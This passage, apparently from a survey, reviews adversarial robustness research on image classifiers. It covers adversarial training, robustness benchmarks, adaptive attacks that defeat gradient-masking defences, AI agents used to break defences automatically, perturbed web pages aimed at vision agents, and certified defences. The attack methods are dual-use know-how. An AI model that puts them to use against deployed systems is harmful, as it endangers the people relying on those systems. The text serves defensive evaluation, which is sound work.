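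On RobustBench, the network from Mądry and colleagues has an ordinary accuracy of 87.14% and a robust accuracy of 44.04%. The original TRADES network, which has the same design, scores 84.92% and 53.08%, so its ordinary accuracy is about two points lower and its robust accuracy about nine points higher.

A larger β doesn't always make a model more robust. In *Vision Transformers Beat WideResNets on Small Scale Datasets Adversarial Robustness* (2025), Wu, Song and colleagues raised β from 2 to 6 on a vision transformer. Ordinary accuracy fell from 95.21% to 93.07%, while robust accuracy peaked at 71.31% with β at 3 and then fell to 70.69%. *Auto-ART* (2026) cites evidence that some TRADES settings hide a network's gradients, which makes the network look more robust than it is.

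### Generated images as extra training data

A network can memorise CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images along with their perturbations, and then do much worse on new images. Since 2021 the best results have come from adding millions of generated images to the training set. Wu and colleagues varied the share of training images drawn from a set of 50 million generated ones. They measured robust accuracy with 40 steps of PGD, which gives slightly higher figures than AutoAttack.

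| Share of generated pictures | Ordinary accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 77.2% | 56.9% |
| 50% | 93.3% | 71.3% |
| 90% | 94.4% | 73.8% |
| 100% | 94.4% | 73.6% |

Training on generated pictures alone worked almost as well as the best mixture. The benefit is probably a little smaller than the first row suggests, because Wu and colleagues trained every network for the same long period, without stopping early when it began to overfit.

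### The best scores so far

In April 2026 the highest robust accuracy on RobustBench for CIFAR-10 was 73.71%, from a network that Bartoldson and colleagues trained with 300 million generated images. For CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes of the same kind of small pictures, a 2023 network by Zekai Wang and colleagues ranked first. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword*, from June 2026, still lists both in first place. For ImageNet, a transformer by Xu and colleagues ranks first in the model collection that Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues present in *RobustBench*. It leads the next network by 0.12 percentage points, or six of the 5,000 test images.

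Wu and colleagues report higher scores for both small-image datasets, from networks that RobustBench does not list. They trained a large vision transformer on CIFAR-10 for 10,000 epochs, five times as long as usual. (One of their tables gives its robust accuracy as 74.94% instead of 74.97%.)

| Dataset and budget | Network | Ordinary accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Bartoldson and colleagues | 93.68% | 73.71% |
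| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Wu and colleagues | 95.76% | 74.97% |
| CIFAR-100, 8/255 | Zekai Wang and colleagues | 75.22% | 42.66% |
| CIFAR-100, 8/255 | Wu and colleagues | 82.45% | 44.07% |
| ImageNet, 4/255 | Xu and colleagues | 78.62% | 59.68% |

The ImageNet figure is higher than the CIFAR-100 ones partly because its budget is half as large.

RobustBench lists two robust accuracies for each network, one under AutoAttack and one under the strongest attack anyone has tried. Croce and colleagues invite outside researchers to submit better attacks, partly because new defences may become adapted to AutoAttack. The entries for *MeanSparse* (2024) show why these outside attacks matter. The method adds a step to a finished robust network. The step replaces any value inside the network that is close to its usual average with that average, so that small variations have no effect. But this also makes the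 gradient zero at those places, which leaves gradient attacks with no direction to follow there. A tailored attack keeps the real step when it computes the network's answer and uses a smooth substitute when it computes the gradient.

| Original network | Without MeanSparse | With it, AutoAttack | With it, tailored attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bartoldson, CIFAR-10 | 73.71% | 75.28% | 73.10% |
| Peng, CIFAR-10 | 71.07% | 72.08% | 68.94% |
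| Wang, CIFAR-100 | 42.66% | 44.78% | 42.25% |

MeanSparse seems to improve all three networks by one to two points under AutoAttack, but they do worse under the tailored attack than they did without MeanSparse.

### How far more data and larger networks can go

Bartoldson and colleagues wanted to know whether CIFAR-10 remains unsolved simply because nobody has trained a large enough network on enough images. They trained networks with 6 million to 316 million weights on 5 million to 100 million generated pictures, and fitted the results with a formula:

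loss = A/N^a + B/D^b + E

N is the number of weights, D is the number of training pictures, and the other letters are constants. The first two terms shrink as the network and the dataset grow. E is the loss that would remain with unlimited weights and training pictures. B and E depend on how closely the generated pictures resemble real ones. The formula predicted the results for two image generators that were not used to fit it.

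The formula showed that the previous best network was too large for the amount of data it was trained on. With the same training computation, a network with 79 million weights instead of 267 million reached 71.59% robust accuracy, almost a percentage point higher. But the formula also predicts that robust accuracy will level off near 90%, even with unlimited perfect data. Reaching that level would take around 10³⁰ calculations, or about 3,000 years on 25,000 of the leading AI chips of 2024.

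To find out where the limit comes from, the researchers had three members of the team and GPT-4 classify the perturbed versions of the 2,629 test images that their best network misclassified under AutoAttack. The people were right about 64% of the time on average. If they classified all the other test images correctly, their accuracy on the full set would be 90.46%.

The researchers judged 727 of the 2,629 images invalid because too few of the four participants could find the labelled object in them. In 39% of these, the network and most of the people made the same mistake. One perturbed picture of a horse no longer looks like a horse. The usual limit on perturbation size is supposed to guarantee that the right answer stays the same, but it apparently fails to do so for about 7% of the CIFAR-10 test set, at least when the attack targets a robust network. A perfect score is therefore unattainable.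 Without the invalid images, the network's robust accuracy rises to 79.49%, but estimated human accuracy rises to 96.46%, so most of the gap remains.

The agreement between the two figures of about 90% may be partly luck. One is an extrapolation to a network nobody can build, and the other comes from three people looking at images made to fool one existing network. These people also made mistakes on the unaltered images, so some of the pictures were hard before the attack. An attack on a more robust network might have to change the visible object more often, which would lower the ceiling further.

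### The cost in ordinary accuracy

Papers on robust networks seldom report how accurate the same networks would have been with ordinary training. Bunzel (2026) calculated this in *VanillaBench* for 186 robust networks on RobustBench. The last two columns show the robust networks' average loss of accuracy on unaltered images, in percentage points.

| Dataset, norm and budget | Ordinary accuracy of robust networks | Loss against a similar network | Loss against the best ordinary model |
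|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, L-infinity, 8/255 | 87.5% | 7.6 | 12.0 |
| CIFAR-10, L2, 0.5 | 91.8% | 3.5 | 7.7 |
| CIFAR-100, L-infinity, 8/255 | 66.6% | 17.5 | 29.5 |
| ImageNet, L-infinity, 4/255 | 73.1% | 8.5 | 17.9 |

(Several of the paper's figure captions give other ranges, which do not fit its own tables.)

The comparison with similar networks is fairer, since the best ordinary models may also be larger or have more training data. But for about half of the robust networks, Bunzel found no published score for exactly the same design and used the score of a related one. With exact matches only, the loss on CIFAR-100 falls to 14.0 points and the other losses change by about half a point or less. A direct comparison on ImageNet shows a similar loss. *A Light Recipe to Train Robust Vision Transformers* (2022) reports accuracies of 80.4% to 82.7% for three transformers after ordinary training,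 and the robust versions on RobustBench score 7.7 to 8.9 points lower.

If ordinary networks rely on useful patterns that an attacker can reverse, like the faint texture in the earlier example of cats and dogs, adversarial training should somewhat reduce accuracy on ordinary images. This loss has shrunk as training sets have grown, and the ten most robust CIFAR-10 networks average 93.65% accuracy on ordinary images. But an ordinary network might also gain from the same generated pictures, so part of that improvement may have little to do with robustness.

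### Gradients that look like objects

Adversarial training also changes what a network responds to. Dimitris Tsipras and colleagues showed in 2018 that the gradient of the loss, displayed as a picture, looks like noise for an ordinary network but follows the edges and parts of the object for an adversarially trained one.

The linear approximation behind FGSM suggests a reason. The damage from the worst perturbation grows with the sum of the network's sensitivities to all the input values, so adversarial training penalises that sum. Slight sensitivities to each of 150,528 values would add up to a large penalty, so the network retains only those that contribute strongly to recognising the object.

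This makes it possible to create images with a classifier. One starts from noise or a photograph and repeatedly changes the pixels to raise the score of a chosen class, going far beyond the limit on changes used in training. With an ordinary network, the result still looks like noise, but with a robust one, recognisable parts of the class appear. In 2019, Shibani Santurkar and colleagues used this procedure with a single robust classifier to generate pictures, turn one kind of object into another and fill in missing regions. The invalid images in the study by Bartoldson and colleagues are probably a small-scale version of the same effect, since fooling a robust network requires changes that look at least a little like the wrong class.

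Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, tested whether robust networks see as people do, using pictures on which the networks disagree. For pairs of networks drawn from four robust ImageNet networks, they searched the inputs of an image generator for pictures that one network would confidently call, say, a lion and the other a race car. Sixty people then chose between the two labels for 1,008 such pictures.

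Each of the four networks matched people's answers on 48.6% to 51.3% of the pictures designed to make it disagree with another network. The average had to be 50%, because the two networks in each pair always gave opposite answers and a person could agree with only one. A network that classified like a person could still have scored about 86%, lowering the others' scores, but none of the four did noticeably better than the rest.

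Seventeen other robust networks, which were not used to make the pictures, offer a more natural comparison. They agreed with individual people 67.3% of the time, while people agreed with one another 81.3% of the time. Networks with higher robust accuracy were no closer to people. The experiment shows that a considerable gap remains, but not whether adversarial training narrowed it, because the researchers did not test ordinary networks on these pictures.

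### Changes outside the budget

Training against a budget of 8/255 does not directly limit how a network responds to larger changes. Croce and colleagues report results on CIFAR-10 pictures altered to look as if they were taken in thick fog. An ordinary network classified 74.4% correctly, while three robust networks classified 38.8%, 31.1% and 22.0% correctly. A common explanation is that robust networks depend more on broad differences in brightness, which fog reduces. Adversarial training does improve average accuracy on CIFAR-10 across many kinds of damage, including noise and blur. On a similar ImageNet test, however, a robust network scored 36.1%, while an ordinary network of a smaller design scored 39.5%.

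None of these tests pasted one object into a picture of another, but there is little reason to expect adversarial training to protect much against this. A pasted baseball changes pixel values by many times the budget. Its stitching is also a bold, visible pattern, the sort of feature adversarial training preserves. A robust network could therefore still use the same detector for stitching and a shark's teeth.

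Networks can instead be trained on visible changes. In *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness*, Zimmerli, Aczel and colleagues (2025) laid semi-transparent coloured patterns over half of the ImageNet training pictures and trained three ResNet-50 networks further on them. The networks became better at handling patterns with new shapes, but not new colours. They had evidently learned to discount particular overlays rather than overlays in general. Six people shown one of these patterns over pictures from ten classes stayed above 93% accuracy, even with the strongest version.

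In the same study, 36 models that had not received this training were tested on patterns, altered objects, artistic styles and ordinary damage. Larger models were harder to fool. The largest version of DINOv2, which learns from images without labels, failed on 10.3% of the pictures it had previously classified correctly. For visible changes like these, a large model and well-chosen training data may help more than training against faint perturbations.

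### Robust versions of CLIP

Many vision-language models reuse CLIP's image encoder, so a robust encoder could protect all of them. Training one from scratch takes a lot of compute, so most researchers start with the already trained CLIP encoder and train it a little further on adversarial images. *Semantic-aware Adversarial Fine-tuning for CLIP* (2026) names TeCoA (2023) as the first such method. TeCoA alters each image to weaken its match with the caption for its class, then trains the encoder to restore that match.

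This ties the encoder to the classes and captions used in training. An image that no longer matches "a photo of a cat" may still match a fuller description of the same cat, and so make a poor training example. *Semantic-aware Adversarial Fine-tuning for CLIP* therefore computes its perturbations against richer descriptions. Christian Schlarmann and colleagues avoided captions altogether in 2024. If F₀ is the original encoder and F the new one, they minimise

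max over δ of ‖F(x + δ) − F₀(x)‖²

so that the new encoder represents a perturbed picture as the original encoder would represent the clean one. A language model trained to work with the old encoder can then use the new one without retraining. *Dual Adversarial Fine-tuning for Enhancing Robustness of Large Vision Language Model* (2026) also trains the encoder once and puts it into LLaVA in place of the original, then tests the combined model on classification, captions and questions about pictures. Another approach, which *Finetune Like You Pretrain* (2026) describes as adversarial prompt tuning, leaves the encoder alone and learns prompts that bring perturbed images back to their correct labels.

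In *Double Visual Defense*, Wang, Xie and colleagues (2025) trained a CLIP model, ΔCLIP, from scratch on adversarial versions of web images. They then continued adversarial training while teaching a LLaVA model to follow instructions about images. ΔCLIP's robust accuracy on ImageNet was about 20% higher than that of the best earlier models. The full system, Δ²LLaVA, improved robustness by about 30% for captioning images and 20% for answering questions about them. It also reasoned better and invented fewer details than the models they compared it with, so robustness did not seem to make the model less useful here.

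Encoders given only a short period of adversarial training have done worse on images that are difficult for other reasons. *Beyond Standard Benchmarks* (2026) compared a robust CLIP with the original on natural variations that tend to mislead vision models, testing how well each could classify images, outline objects and answer questions about images. The robust version did worse in most cases. Replacing a model's encoder to stop faint perturbations may therefore lead to more errors on unusual images that nobody has tampered with.

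## Purification, detection and certificates, and how defences are tested

Adversarial training takes a lot of computation and lowers accuracy on ordinary images, so many researchers have looked for defences that don't change how the classifier is trained. Most of these defences did well in their designers' tests but failed when other people attacked them. In response, some researchers worked out how to test defences properly, and others looked for defences that come with a mathematical proof.

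### Cleaning images, rejecting them and adding randomness

Purification means removing the perturbation before classifying the image. If g is the cleaning step and f is the classifier, the defended system computes f(g(x)) for an image x. The cleaning step can be as simple as JPEG compression, which discards fine detail. Newer methods add enough random noise to mask the perturbation, then use a diffusion model to remove the noise. *Keep It Real* (2025) describes the aim as moving the picture back to the range of natural images, where the classifier works well. The same purifier can protect many classifiers without retraining them. The main drawback is the computation, since cleaning one picture can take several hundred steps.

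A detector is meant to recognise adversarial images and reject them. One detector, by Roth and colleagues, adds random noise to an image and checks how the logits change. It is based on the assumption that noise hardly changes the logits of an ordinary image but considerably changes those of an adversarial one.

Other defences make the classifier unpredictable, for example by adding noise to the input or switching off units at random, so an attacker can't know exactly which calculation the network will perform.

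### Gradient masking

PGD and similar attacks need a gradient that leads towards an error. Some defences make the gradient useless without removing the adversarial images, so the attack fails and the defence looks robust. This is called gradient masking.

Suppose a cleaning step rounds every pixel value to the nearest tenth. A very small change to a value of 0.23 leaves the rounded value at 0.2, so the gradient is zero and PGD has no direction to follow. But adding 8/255, or about 0.031, raises the value to 0.261, which rounds to 0.3. The attacker can still change what the classifier receives, here by 0.1, about three times the budget.

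Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, describe three causes of useless gradients and a way around each:

- **Steps without a usable gradient**, such as rounding. The attacker replaces the step with a smooth approximation when computing the gradient, as in the tailored attack on MeanSparse. Cleaning changes a picture only slightly, so the attacker can often pretend that g(x) = x and use the gradient of f at the cleaned picture.
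- **Randomness.** Each run gives a different gradient, so the attacker averages the gradients from many runs, as in the search for a printable patch.
- **Very long calculations**, which can make gradients shrink to almost nothing or grow enormously. The attacker rewrites the problem in terms of other variables, so that the gradient doesn't have to pass through the whole calculation.

They also list five signs that an attack isn't working properly: a single gradient step works better than many, an attack without gradients works better than one with them, random sampling finds errors that gradient attacks miss, allowing larger changes to the image doesn't help the attacker, or allowing unlimited changes still leaves some images correctly classified. An attacker with no limit could replace the whole picture, so a working attack should reduce accuracy to zero.

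Many researchers came to treat the absence of the usual signs of gradient masking as proof that a defence was sound. Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022) warn against this in *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security*, because some defences that add noise inside the network mask their gradients without showing all of these signs.

### The re-evaluations of 2018 and 2020

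Athalye and colleagues examined nine defences accepted at ICLR 2018, a leading machine learning conference. Seven relied on masked gradients. Their new attacks completely broke six of these, leaving accuracies of 0% to 9%, and partly broke the seventh. The remaining two defences, including the method of Mądry and colleagues, used forms of adversarial training.

Researchers then began to test their defences with adaptive attacks, which are designed for a particular defence. Almost no papers did this in 2017, but nearly all did by 2020. But in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) circumvented all 13 of the recent defences they examined, although almost all of the original papers had included adaptive attacks. Many of those papers had reused an attack that broke an earlier defence.

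Roth and colleagues reported that their detector, one of the 13, caught 71.4% of adversarial images on CIFAR-10 at a budget of 8/255. Tramèr and colleagues noticed that standard attacks produce unusual logits. PGD makes the network far more confident than it is about ordinary pictures, while Carlini-Wagner stops as soon as the answer changes, so a little noise can change it back. Tramèr and colleagues instead took an ordinary picture of another class and adjusted the perturbation until the adversarial image had logits similar to that picture's. The detector caught only 10% to 17% of these images. When the attack also averaged over the detector's random noise, the detector caught none, and the classifier misclassified them all.

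Another of the 13 defences masked its gradients on purpose. It keeps only the largest activations in each layer and sets the rest to zero. A tiny change to the picture alters which activations are kept, so the loss jumps and its gradient is useful only over very short distances. Tramèr and colleagues averaged the gradient over 20,000 randomly altered copies of the picture at each step. This reduced the accuracy of an ordinarily trained network from a claimed 13.1% to 0%, and that of an adversarially trained one from 50.0% to 0.16%. Adversarial training alone gives much higher accuracy under attack, so adding the defence made the network weaker.

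This is the defence by Xiao's team in the earlier AutoAttack table, where a version of it kept 18.5% accuracy. A fixed set of attacks can thus expose a weak defence and still overstate its robustness.

By March 2025, later attacks had defeated more than thirty defences from peer-reviewed papers, according to *AutoAdvExBench* (Carlini, Rando and colleagues, 2025).

### Ensemble Everything Everywhere

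*Ensemble everything everywhere* (Fort and Lakshminarayanan, August 2024) reported robust accuracies of about 72% on CIFAR-10 and 48% on CIFAR-100 at 8/255, without adversarial training. The CIFAR-100 figure was about five points above the best network on RobustBench. With light adversarial training, the figures rose to about 78% and 51%.

The defence shrinks each picture to several resolutions, from 32 by 32 down to 4 by 4 pixels, adds random noise, shifts and colour changes to each copy, and gives the network all the copies at once. It also trains a small classifier on each of many layers, because when an attack makes the whole network label a dog as a car, the classifiers on earlier layers often still label it a dog. Finally, it combines the layers' answers with a rule called CrossMax, which is meant to stop one badly fooled layer from deciding the result.

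In the invented example below, an attack has fooled only the third layer.

| | Dog logit | Cat logit | Dog, adjusted | Cat, adjusted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Layer 1 | 4 | 1 | 0 | −3 |
| Layer 2 | 3 | 1 | 0 | −2 |
| Layer 3 | 0 | 10 | −10 | 0 |

Averaging the logits gives 2.3 for dog and 4 for cat, so the attack succeeds. CrossMax first subtracts each layer's highest logit from all of that layer's logits, which gives the last two columns. It then subtracts the highest value in each class's column, which is zero here. The version for separate networks then takes the median for each class, which gives 0 for dog and −2 for cat, so the answer is still "dog". The version for layers of a single network uses a high-ranking value, such as the third highest, instead of the median.

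Fort and Lakshminarayanan had two reasons to trust their result. The defence withstood AutoAttack, and changing a picture to raise its score for a class made recognisable parts of that class appear in it, as happens with adversarially trained networks.

Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense*, found severe gradient masking. The randomness made the loss extremely jagged, and CrossMax made the problem worse because its output for each class depends on one layer at a time, and that layer can change during the attack. In one test, they altered the final layer so that every picture had an adversarial image close by, but the original attack found one for only 60% of the pictures.

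In their own attack, they replaced CrossMax with a plain average to compute the perturbation, then tried that perturbation on the real defence. They trained the networks with the released code and tested 100 pictures from each dataset. Rows four to six each add something to the attack in the row above.

| Attack | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 88.9% | 64.1% |
| AutoAttack | 61.8% | 47.9% |
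| PGD, 500 steps | 54.0% | 34.6% |
| Computed without CrossMax | 32.6% | 22.2% |
| Gradients averaged over the randomness | 27.5% | 19.5% |
| More averaging and a margin loss | 11.3% | 13.8% |
| Best of this and a similar attack using APGD | 10.9% | 13.6% |

The starting figure for CIFAR-10 is 61.8% instead of 72% because the larger networks behind the original claim were not public.

The first version of this re-evaluation reported accuracies near zero, but its attack exceeded the budget. *A Note on Implementation Errors in Recent Adaptive Attacks Against Multi-Resolution Self-Ensembles* (Fort, 2025) showed that the attack ran in up to 20 rounds and applied the 8/255 limit to the change from the previous round's output instead of from the original picture, so the total change could reach 160/255. Zhang and colleagues acknowledged the error, and the table gives their corrected figures. They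 now save the finished images to disk and check them with a separate program.

Fort also attacked a stronger version of the defence within the proper budget and measured a preliminary accuracy of just over 20% on CIFAR-100, which is better than 13.6% but less than half of the original claim. Some of the successful attacks seemed to fool people too. At a lecture, Fort showed the audience a perturbed house and a perturbed sea with a short list of possible labels, and most people chose "road" and "mountain", as the network had. Two selected pictures can't show how common this is, and the short list may have influenced the answers.

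The case also shows that a network can have gradients that look like objects without being very robust.

### Diffusion purification under attack

Diffusion models are random and very deep, so they are difficult to attack with gradients. *Demystifying Adversarial Robustness in Diffusion Models* (2025) cites a thorough re-evaluation which found that earlier papers had overestimated how much robustness diffusion models add. One cause was the adjoint method, which estimates gradients through a diffusion model without storing every step. *NADD* (2026) notes that this method can make a defence look better than it is. *NADD* instead averages gradients over 20 random runs, but this takes so much computation that the paper reports robust accuracy on only 512 pictures.

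*Agentic-Level Adversarial Purification* (2026) tests purification for AI agents that look at web pages. The table gives accuracy on perturbed pages from online shops, first when the attacker doesn't know about the defence and then when the attacker targets it.

| Defence | Pages | Attacker unaware | Tailored attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| JPEG compression | 60 | 40.0% | 8.3% |
| Random noise | 60 | 39.6% | 12.1% |
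| SSNI (diffusion) | 20 | 45.0% | 30.0% |
| DiffCAP (diffusion) | 20 | 25.0% | 10.0% |

SSNI kept the most accuracy, but the test used only 20 pages, so its true accuracy under the tailored attack could be anywhere from about 10% to 50%. That attack averaged over two random runs per step, whereas Zhang and colleagues used 100, so a stronger attack might lower accuracy further.

### AI agents as testers

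In 2020 Tramèr and colleagues concluded that adaptive attacks "cannot be automated", because each defence needs its own. In *AutoAdvExBench* (2025), Carlini, Debenedetti and colleagues tested whether language models could produce such attacks. They gave AI agents the code of 51 real defences and of 24 defences that researchers had rewritten as teaching exercises. An attack counted as successful if it cut accuracy to less than half its normal level. The best single agent on the real defences, using Claude Opus 4, broke 30% of them and 79% of the exercises. Together, the agents broke 37% of the real defences and 87% of the exercises.

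Much of the difficulty came from messy research code. In the March 2025 version of the benchmark, the best agent ran 31 of the 51 real defences in the required form, obtained usable gradients for 22 and broke 11. No agent broke any of the 16 defences written for an old version of the TensorFlow library, because the agents kept calling functions that version doesn't have. They also failed to get around masked gradients when a gradient existed but didn't help the attack.

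These models date from 2025 or earlier, so the results probably understate what agents can do in late 2026. In related work on language models, *Claudini* reports that AI agents with access to more than 30 published attacks invented new ones that worked better.

### Randomised smoothing

A certificate is a proof that no change within a stated limit can alter the classifier's answer, so a cleverer attack cannot later overturn it. Randomised smoothing, the first method to make certificates practical for ImageNet, adds random noise to many copies of a picture, classifies each copy and takes the most common answer. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019) proved how large a change this answer can withstand in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*.

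Let σ be the standard deviation of the noise, pA the probability that a noisy copy gets the most common label, and pB the probability of the runner-up. The answer cannot change for any perturbation with an L2 norm below the certified radius

R = (σ/2) × (Φ⁻¹(pA) − Φ⁻¹(pB))

Φ⁻¹ turns a probability into a position on the standard bell curve. For example, 99% of the curve lies below 2.33, so Φ⁻¹(0.99) is 2.33, and by symmetry Φ⁻¹(0.01) is −2.33. With σ = 0.5, pA = 0.99 and pB = 0.01, the radius is 0.25 × 4.65, or about 1.16.

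The proof works because a perturbation δ moves the whole cloud of noisy copies by the same amount. If the move is small compared with σ, the old and new clouds largely overlap, and no classifier can treat them very differently. Cohen and colleagues show that, with two classes, the worst possible classifier has a flat boundary at right angles to δ. The probability of the original label then falls from pA to

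Φ(Φ⁻¹(pA) − ‖δ‖₂/σ)

In the example, a perturbation of size 1 lowers the top class's probability from 99% to 63%, which is still a majority. The probability reaches 50% at a perturbation size of 1.16. The proof assumes nothing about the network, so it covers any design. pA and pB alone cannot guarantee a larger radius.

Nobody can calculate pA exactly for a neural network, so the program estimates a safe lower limit from a sample. Even if 1,000 noisy copies all get the same label, one can say with 99.9% confidence only that pA is at least 0.993, which gives a radius of 1.23 when σ is 0.5. If 100,000 copies all get the same label, the radius rises to 1.9, so large certificates need a lot of computation for each picture.

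A radius of 1.16 is small for an ImageNet picture. An attacker who spreads a change of that size evenly over all 150,528 values moves each value by less than one of its 255 steps. Changing every value by 8/255 gives an L2 norm of 0.031 × √150,528, or about 12. Changing each of the 7,500 values in a 50 by 50 pixel patch by 0.3 gives 0.3 × √7,500, or about 26.

Cohen and colleagues reported these results for ImageNet in 2019. Certified accuracy is the share of test images that the smoothed classifier labels correctly with a certificate of at least the given radius.

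| Noise σ | Ordinary accuracy | L2 radius | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 67% | 0.5 | 49% |
| 0.50 | 57% | 1.0 | 37% |
| 0.50 | 57% | 2.0 | 19% |
| 1.00 | 44% | 3.0 | 12% |

More noise allows a larger radius but makes the pictures harder to recognise. In 2022 Nicholas Carlini and colleagues raised certified accuracy to 71% at a radius of 0.5 by using a diffusion model to remove the noise from each copy before classifying it. Purification has a guarantee here because the proof covers the diffusion model and the classifier together, as a single classifier.

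### Certificates against patches

Patch certificates limit the area that an attacker can change, and allow any pixel values inside it. The best-known method, PatchCleanser, covers parts of the picture with masks. It uses a set of masks large enough that, wherever the patch is, at least one of them hides it completely. It then classifies the picture as follows:

1. It applies each mask in turn. If the network gives the same label every time, PatchCleanser returns that label.
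2. If the labels differ, it takes each mask that produced a minority label and adds every other mask to it in turn. If all of these pictures get the same minority label, it returns that label.
3. Otherwise it returns the majority label from the first round.

An image gets a certificate if the network labels the clean version correctly under every possible pair of masks. To see why this is enough, suppose an attacker adds a patch and mask M hides it. With M on, the attacked image is identical to the clean one, so the network labels it correctly. If every mask in the first round gives the same label, that label must therefore be correct. If some other mask gives a wrong label, adding M hides the patch and restores the correct label, so PatchCleanser rejects the wrong one. If the correct label is in the minority, it survives the second round, because M hides the patch whatever second mask is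 added.

*A Survey of Adversarial Defenses in Vision-based Systems* (2025) reports that PatchCleanser has a certified accuracy of 62.1% on ImageNet against a square patch covering 2% of the picture, and an ordinary accuracy of 83.9%. *CertMask* (2025) still treats PatchCleanser as the leading method to improve on.

The share of pictures that PatchCleanser can certify depends heavily on how well the network copes with masks. *Certified Defense against Adversarial Patches on Traffic Signs via Mask-Aware Training* (2026) reports that, for patches covering 2.4% of the picture, PatchCleanser certified only 1.7% and 4.8% of pictures of German traffic signs with two ordinary networks. After the networks were trained to handle masks, it certified 53.5% and 60.0%, and their ordinary accuracy fell by 0.6 and 2.4 points. Checking one picture took 666 runs of the network, one for each of the 36 masks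 and each of their 630 pairs.

These figures come from clean test pictures with known labels. In use, a picture may already contain a patch, and nobody knows the right answer. *MRCert* (2026) tries to certify such pictures. Another approach guarantees only a warning whenever a patch changes the answer. This is easier, and the method in *Toward Patch Robustness Certification and Detection for Deep Learning Systems* (2025) can certify almost every picture that its classifier labels correctly, for patches covering about 2% of the picture.

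A patch certificate applies whatever the patch shows, so it would cover a pasted photograph of a baseball as well as a computed pattern, if the ball were small enough. The network could still treat stitching as evidence for a shark, but one of the masks would hide the ball. Researchers usually test patches that cover 1% to 3% of the picture. On ImageNet, 2% is a square of about 32 by 32 pixels, and a patch of 50 by 50 pixels covers 5%. But the words that fooled CLIP changed 7% to 8% of the pixels, and the natural images that SNAFUE pasted in covered about 15% of the picture.

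Larger patches require larger masks. With 36 masks arranged in a six-by-six grid, each must be 64 pixels wide to be sure of hiding a 32-pixel patch, and two can cover 16% of the picture. To hide a patch that covers 15% of the picture, each mask must be about 109 pixels wide, and two can cover nearly half the picture, often including the object the network is supposed to recognise.
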